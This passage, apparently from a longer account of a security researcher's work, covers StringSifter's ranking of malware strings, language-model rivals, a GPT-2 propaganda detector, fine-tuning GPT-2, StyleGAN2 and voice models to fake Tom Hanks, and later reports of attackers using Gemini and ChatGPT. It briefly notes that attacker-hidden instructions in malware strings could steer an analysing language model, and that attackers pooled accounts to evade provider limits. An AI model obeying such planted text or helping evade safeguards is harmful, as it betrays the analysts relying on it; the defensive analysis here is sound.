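Analysts disagree about which strings are relevant partly because they do different jobs. According to the patent, people responding to a break-in want to know where else the malware might be on the network, while threat intelligence analysts look for text that links it to earlier malware. StringSifter gives both groups the same ranking, even though an odd spelling mistake in an error message might be useless to the responders and the best clue for the threat intelligence analysts.

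The patent also suggests that a larger training set reduces the effect of individual analysts' biases. Analysts' errors partly cancel out when they err in different directions, but if one faulty rule labels millions of strings, more data just repeats the error. The trained model can generalise beyond the rules to some extent because it also learns from features such as character patterns, but the rules still define what it is trained to predict.

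Attackers can also hide text from Strings by encrypting it or building it only while the program runs. Tully therefore recommended running StringSifter on the output of FLOSS, another FLARE tool, which recovers many hidden strings. *FLOSS Version 2.0* (Ballenthin, Raabe and Stancill, 2022) describes a later release that added a new recovery technique and made the tool faster. *GoStringUngarbler* (Dong, 2025) presents a more specialised FLARE tool for malware with strings encrypted by software called garble.

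An attacker could add 100 convincing but false web addresses to a piece of malware. These might fill the top 100 places in the ranking and push the real clues below them. Because StringSifter is free, the attacker could run it on the malware beforehand to check that the decoys worked. The developers did not report a test against such decoys. In the string-based detector in CrowdStrike's *Building a String-Based Machine Learning Model to Detect Malicious Activity*, adding text to a string can never make a match less likely. This stops an attacker from disguising a bad string with harmless words, but it would not stop decoys from filling the top of a ranked list.

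### Release, patent and upkeep

The four developers filed for their patent in June 2019, after Tully's first post and before the release. The US patent office granted it in January 2023, with Mandiant as the owner. It also covers systems that do more than StringSifter, such as automatically quarantining a file if its strings score high enough. A false alarm in such a system would block a legitimate program, which is a more serious error than ranking strings badly.

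The team released the trained model but not the labels or the training code, according to the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Anyone can run StringSifter, but outsiders can't inspect its labels, repeat its training or update it. Updating matters because the model learned from malware associated with the first version of EMBER, a public dataset from 2017, and malware has changed since then.

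StringSifter is still available but shows little sign of active development. piwheels' *stringsifter* lists six versions, the last from July 2023, and ecosyste.ms dates the latest code change to July 2024. A software directory's page, *StringSifter*, gives July 2026 as the last update. That update may not have changed the code, since ecosyste.ms records "updated" and "pushed" dates separately, and in 2025 they were ten months apart.

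People still download StringSifter. The undated *Package Usage* page on code.gouv.fr shows 9,037 downloads in a month, although automated systems may account for many of them. Cortex XSOAR, a commercial security product, has a script that runs the tool, documented on its *StringSifter* page.

### Language models and the same task

Language models can now judge the relevance of text without a purpose-built set of labels. In *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues used strings to identify which of 67 families a malicious file belonged to. Their system named the right family 40% of the time when GPT-3.5 selected the meaningful strings, and 31% when strings were selected by frequency. Using a fine-tuned language model for the final decision lowered accuracy slightly, to 37% from the 40% achieved with a simpler measure of similarity,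 partly because the model struggled with garbled text. Hidden strings also remained a problem, and for some families, adding text captured while the malware ran improved accuracy by up to 400%.

*Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025) comes closer to StringSifter's method. Its program, SiftRank, has a language model compare a few items at a time and combines the answers into a ranking. The user describes what counts as relevant in plain language, so an incident responder and a threat intelligence analyst could rank the same list differently. In one test, SiftRank looked for the functions that fixed a security flaw and ranked the right group first out of 119. This took 99 seconds and 7,622 requests to a small OpenAI model, and cost $0.82. If ranking a file's strings cost the same, 10,000 files would cost about $8,200, while StringSifter runs on the analyst's own computer for almost nothing.

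Other systems have the language model do more of the investigation. FLARE's manager, Alex Berry, co-wrote *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash* (Quintero, Berry and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a fast, inexpensive model could examine malware in bulk. By February 2026, Google had made an AI service called Agentic generally available, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Release Notes*, and its notes for *May 18th, 2026* announced deeper analysis of malware file formats. REMnux, a free collection of malware-analysis tools, now lets analysts direct AI agents and guides the agents on which tools to run and how to interpret the results. Such an agent can use a list of strings as one source of evidence among several, and can check a suspicious address against what the program does.

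An agent can still benefit from a cheap first pass like StringSifter's, because reading thousands of junk strings costs money and, as Chen and colleagues found, noisy text can confuse a language model. Planted text also creates a new risk, because a language model might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a string, whereas a decoy can only make StringSifter rank strings in the wrong order.

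## Influence campaigns and synthetic media with Lee Foster

In November 2019, two months after the release of StringSifter, Tully published a study with Sajidur Rahman and Lee Foster on detecting political propaganda on social media. Foster ran FireEye's analysis of information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to influence opinion, often through false social media accounts. For example, staff in one country might pose as angry voters in another and repeat the same story from hundreds of accounts.

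Foster had worked in political risk and joined FireEye when it acquired iSIGHT Partners, according to InfoconDB's speaker biography, *Lee Foster*. He had master's degrees in political science and in intelligence and international security, and was studying for another in data science. The 2019 study came out of a three-month summer internship, presumably Rahman's. Tully and Foster's Black Hat slides, *Repurposing Neural Networks* (2020), list Rahman's affiliation as the University of Florida.

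### A detector for troll posts

Rahman and colleagues wanted a program that could pick suspicious posts out of ordinary traffic for analysts to check. They started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from more than 8 million web pages. They took their examples of propaganda from four public collections of posts by accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known as a "troll factory". The largest collection had almost 3 million tweets.

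GPT-2 uses a method called attention to weight earlier words when predicting the next one. It represents the current word by a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier word by a list called a key. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for each earlier word. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. In one post from the fine-tuned model, part of the network drew mainly on "ban", "Immigrants" and "disgrace" in predicting a hashtag sign after "America". The team suggested that analysts could use such links to find a campaign's recurring themes and connect accounts with similar wording.

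The team fine-tuned a separate model on each of the three Twitter collections to choose training data for the detector, holding back a third of the posts for testing. They measured each model's perplexity on the test posts from all three collections. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scores 18.3 on text like its own training data. Each fine-tuned model did best on its own collection. The one trained on Twitter's official release had the lowest average perplexity, so the team used posts from that release as their examples of propaganda.

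Their harmless examples came from verified accounts, which mostly belonged to public figures and organisations. The detector learned to label posts and predict the next word at the same time, because the second task sped up training and helped it handle new posts. On about 66,000 test posts, the team reported a high "area under the curve" (AUC), but gave the number only in a graph. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random propaganda post higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

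Verified accounts are a poor substitute for ordinary users. A senator's press office writes differently from a troll posing as an angry voter, so the detector could have scored well just by telling official from informal writing. Posts by real angry voters would have been a harder and more useful comparison. The test posts also came from the same Russian operation as the training posts, so the team had little evidence for their conclusion that the detector "should generalize well" to new material.

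Propaganda posts are also rare. Suppose 100 posts in 100,000 belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 campaign posts and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. Such a detector could help analysts decide what to read first, as the team intended, but a platform could not safely use it to delete posts automatically.

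The team had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write troll posts, which were short, angry and convincing. The team warned that people running a campaign usually have to learn the tone and concerns of their target audience, and that a fine-tuned model might let them skip this laborious step.

### The argument of the 2020 talk

Tully and Foster developed this warning in their Black Hat talk the following August. Their argument has four premises:

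- Training a large generative model from scratch is expensive.
- Anyone can download a published model and fine-tune it for tens of dollars.
- A fake only has to be good enough for people who are reading in a hurry.
- Fine-tuning on private data makes the output harder to detect.

Tully and Foster concluded that synthetic media would help influence campaigns grow cheaply and avoid detection. To support this, they adapted three models that other researchers had published within the previous year. The table compares the models' original training with the training needed to adapt them. GPUs and TPUs are chips suited to training neural networks.

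| | StyleGAN2 (faces) | SV2TTS (voices) | GPT-2 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70,000 photos | over 2,500 hours of speech | over 8 million web pages |
| Original training | 9 days on 8 GPUs | about 25 days on 4 GPUs | over a week on 32 TPUs |
| Data for the fake | a few hundred photos of Tom Hanks | a few recordings of Hanks | posts by Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Computing for the fake | under a day on 1 GPU | a laptop | a few hours on 1 GPU |

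According to the slides, training GPT-2 cost $43,000, roughly a thousand times as much as fine-tuning it. Those figures cover only computing. A campaign also needs accounts that platforms don't shut down, people who understand the audience, and followers, and cheaper models do little to reduce those costs.

### Faces, voices and posts

StyleGAN2 contains two networks. A generator produces images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs, and training the two against each other improves the generator's images. The published model produces faces of people who don't exist. Tully and Foster continued its training on cropped photos of Hanks until it could produce any number of new portraits of him. Wired's reporter noticed odd neck folds and skin textures at full size, but thought the images could easily pass as real at the size of a profile picture.

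SV2TTS copies a voice using three networks. The first reduces a recording to a short list of numbers that describes the speaker. The second combines this description with a written sentence to produce a spectrogram, a map of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. The third turns the spectrogram into sound. The pair had their imitation of Hanks read political statements they had written. They thought it resembled his voice, but acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that the imitation sounded "somewhat robotic". They called the copying process fine-tuning, but they also described using the model as a "feature extractor", which suggests that they did not change its weights. If so, copying a voice was even easier than their general argument implied.

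For text, they used GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Russian posts, as in the 2019 study. The original model writes fairly formal prose, but the fine-tuned version often ended its posts with hashtags and emojis.

The demonstrations showed that two specialists could make these fakes cheaply, but Tully and Foster didn't test how many people would believe them. They argued that fakes need only be "good enough" because people on social media read quickly, expect mistakes and poor sound, and barely look at profile pictures. Seymour and Tully had made much the same argument about clumsy tweets when they presented SNAP_R.

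Foster's field offered more direct evidence. FireEye had already found computer-generated profile pictures in several campaigns, including pro-China networks that posted about the Hong Kong protests and COVID-19. Some pictures in a pro-Cuban network still had part of a caption stating that software had generated them. But these campaigns seem to have used ready-made faces, so they are better evidence that crude fakes were useful than that attackers needed to fine-tune anything.

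Tully and Foster expected attackers to become more ambitious. In a campaign FireEye called Distinguished Impersonator, people posing as journalists had asked real experts for interviews that would advance Iranian political interests. With a cloned voice, such impersonators could fake an interview without contacting the expert, leaving investigators fewer messages and contact details to trace. According to the slides, the most valuable targets, such as politicians and journalists, are also the easiest to copy because so many recordings of them are public.

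### Testing a detector on fine-tuned text

The pair tested their claim about detection with a program that OpenAI had released after GPT-2. It used another language model, RoBERTa, to score each text between 0 and 1, and classified anything above 0.5 as machine-written. Its accuracy fell from over 97% on text from the original GPT-2 to around 78% on the fine-tuned posts.

The result shows that a detector can do well on a model's usual output and much worse after someone fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole drop, because the fine-tuned posts were also shorter, and earlier work had found short texts harder to classify. Short samples from the original GPT-2 would have helped separate the two effects. Tully and Foster acknowledged that length, data, model size and training settings all needed further study. Because their posts came from a single source, they also could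 not tell whether other languages or subjects would produce a similar drop.

They were more concerned that an attacker could fine-tune a model on private data, leaving defenders without suitable examples for training a detector. The experiment did not test this, since the Russian posts were public. A defender could have fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same posts, generated new ones and retrained the detector on them. If accuracy had then returned to 97%, the drop would have been due to an outdated detector, which is easier to fix than a lack of data. Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* concluded more broadly that the more someone customises a model or its data, the harder the fakes are to catch.

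### Safeguards and the case for open models

Tully and Foster recommended several kinds of defence:

- **Detection:** researchers should develop better classifiers and study the visual flaws that generators leave behind, such as mismatched ears.
- **Proof of origin:** developers should work on watermarks, which mark content as synthetic, and on digital signatures, which help to show where a recording came from.
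- **Commercial providers:** companies that sell synthetic media should acknowledge the potential for abuse and guard against it.
- **Public education:** people should learn about the risk without exaggeration, which the slides call "disinformation about disinformation".
- **Law:** governments should develop rules for synthetic media and information operations. The slides cite AB 730, a Californian law on deceptive recordings of election candidates.

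Watermarks suit commercial services better than published models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can often remove the code that adds the mark. The advice to providers addressed a gap, since marketing firms already sold synthetic media and Defense One reported from the talk that very few checked whether the person in a fake had agreed to it. A sponsor who hired such a firm could also deny involvement more easily.

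Tully and Foster described sharing models as a healthy system that speeds up science, because researchers can reproduce and build on one another's results. They also argued that sharing lowers the barrier for non-experts, including malicious ones. They did not ask laboratories to stop publishing models, but urged the security community to help reduce the harm.

Their own work benefited from openness. The 2019 team built its detector from GPT-2, and the 2020 test used a detector that OpenAI had published. An intern and two security specialists could not easily have trained such models from scratch. The slides list other beneficial uses, including helping people with speech disorders and hiding activists' identities. Threatpost also mentioned detecting malicious bots.

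On the other hand, a laboratory cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, while a company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close their accounts. This control is incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who registered accounts automatically and pooled them to get around restrictions. Whether openness does more good than harm depends on how much misuse it adds beyond what attackers could do with commercial services, and Tully and Foster did not try to measure that.

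### What happened to influence campaigns

Tully called 2020 the "calm before the storm", according to Threatpost. He and Foster expected synthetic media to become cheaper, easier to make, more common and more convincing, and to spread from headshots to full bodies and video. Analysts at Mandiant and Google later reported what attackers were doing, but Tully is not a named author of any of the reports discussed here. Most carry only the group's name, and the November 2026 edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group names four other people as authors.

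Three years after the talk, the forecast looked right about pictures but premature about other media. Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023), in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, reported generated profile photos in campaigns aligned with ten countries. Manipulated video had also appeared, including a March 2022 fake of Ukraine's president announcing surrender. But Mandiant had seen little or no synthetic audio in coordinated campaigns, and no campaign that used large language models to write its posts. Part of that gap may exist because analysts can miss short machine-written posts, which may lack clues like the distorted ear or earring often found in a generated face.

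Google could observe text more directly once attackers began using its chatbot, Gemini. Its first major report, in January 2025, covered misuse during 2024. Iran accounted for three-quarters of the use of Gemini for influence campaigns, according to *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a summary by the think tank FDD. Google concluded at the time that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

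Google Threat Intelligence Group later reported similar findings in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November. Campaigns had used Gemini for research, translation and drafting articles, but the group wrote that none had gained "breakthrough capabilities". It had not found the articles in circulation, or evidence that attempts to automate the work had succeeded. It reached the same conclusion in February and May 2026. According to Mitchell's (2026) summary of the September edition, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Google still saw no major leap in influence operations and had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live campaign.

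These reports contradict the 2020 argument less than they may seem to. Tully and Foster mainly predicted cheaper and larger campaigns, and Google did find that AI made operators more productive. But the reports lack evidence that the extra output made much difference. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly argues that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

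Some of the specific predictions have since nearly come true. In May 2026, Google described videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that seemed to use cloned voices of real journalists. The makers had added false audio and a montage to part of a genuine news report. Tully and Foster had imagined something similar with invented interviews. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, an Iranian one with fake journalists and a Russian one with a fake research centre.

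The Russian case also shows that people still did much of the work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited staff in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees, rather than a language model, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents. They needed an organisation that looked real as well as convincing text.

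The pair had not considered that synthetic media might mislead chatbots as well as people, as it did during the 2026 US elections. On 20 October, a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused a Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated some of the video's false claims. When a chatbot repeats such claims, they can reach people who never saw the original and may seem more trustworthy.

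### Social engineering since the talk

Google has found clearer evidence of attackers using AI for social engineering, which Tully studied earlier at ZeroFOX. In 2025, its analysts saw a North Korean group use fake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install malware. The same group used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, which let it approach people in a language its members may not have spoken well.

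By late 2025, attackers were also using language models to hold believable conversations over several messages before sending anything harmful. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* calls this "rapport-building phishing". An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. The group could plan a whole approach from a short biography, whereas SNAP_R had needed a target's posts to choose a topic for one tweet.

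In another case, an attacker used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had looked up. Google could connect the use of AI to an attack, which it had not been able to do with the propaganda articles. But its reports give no click-through rates and no comparison with similar attacks written by people, so they show that attackers found the tools useful, but not how many more victims they gained.
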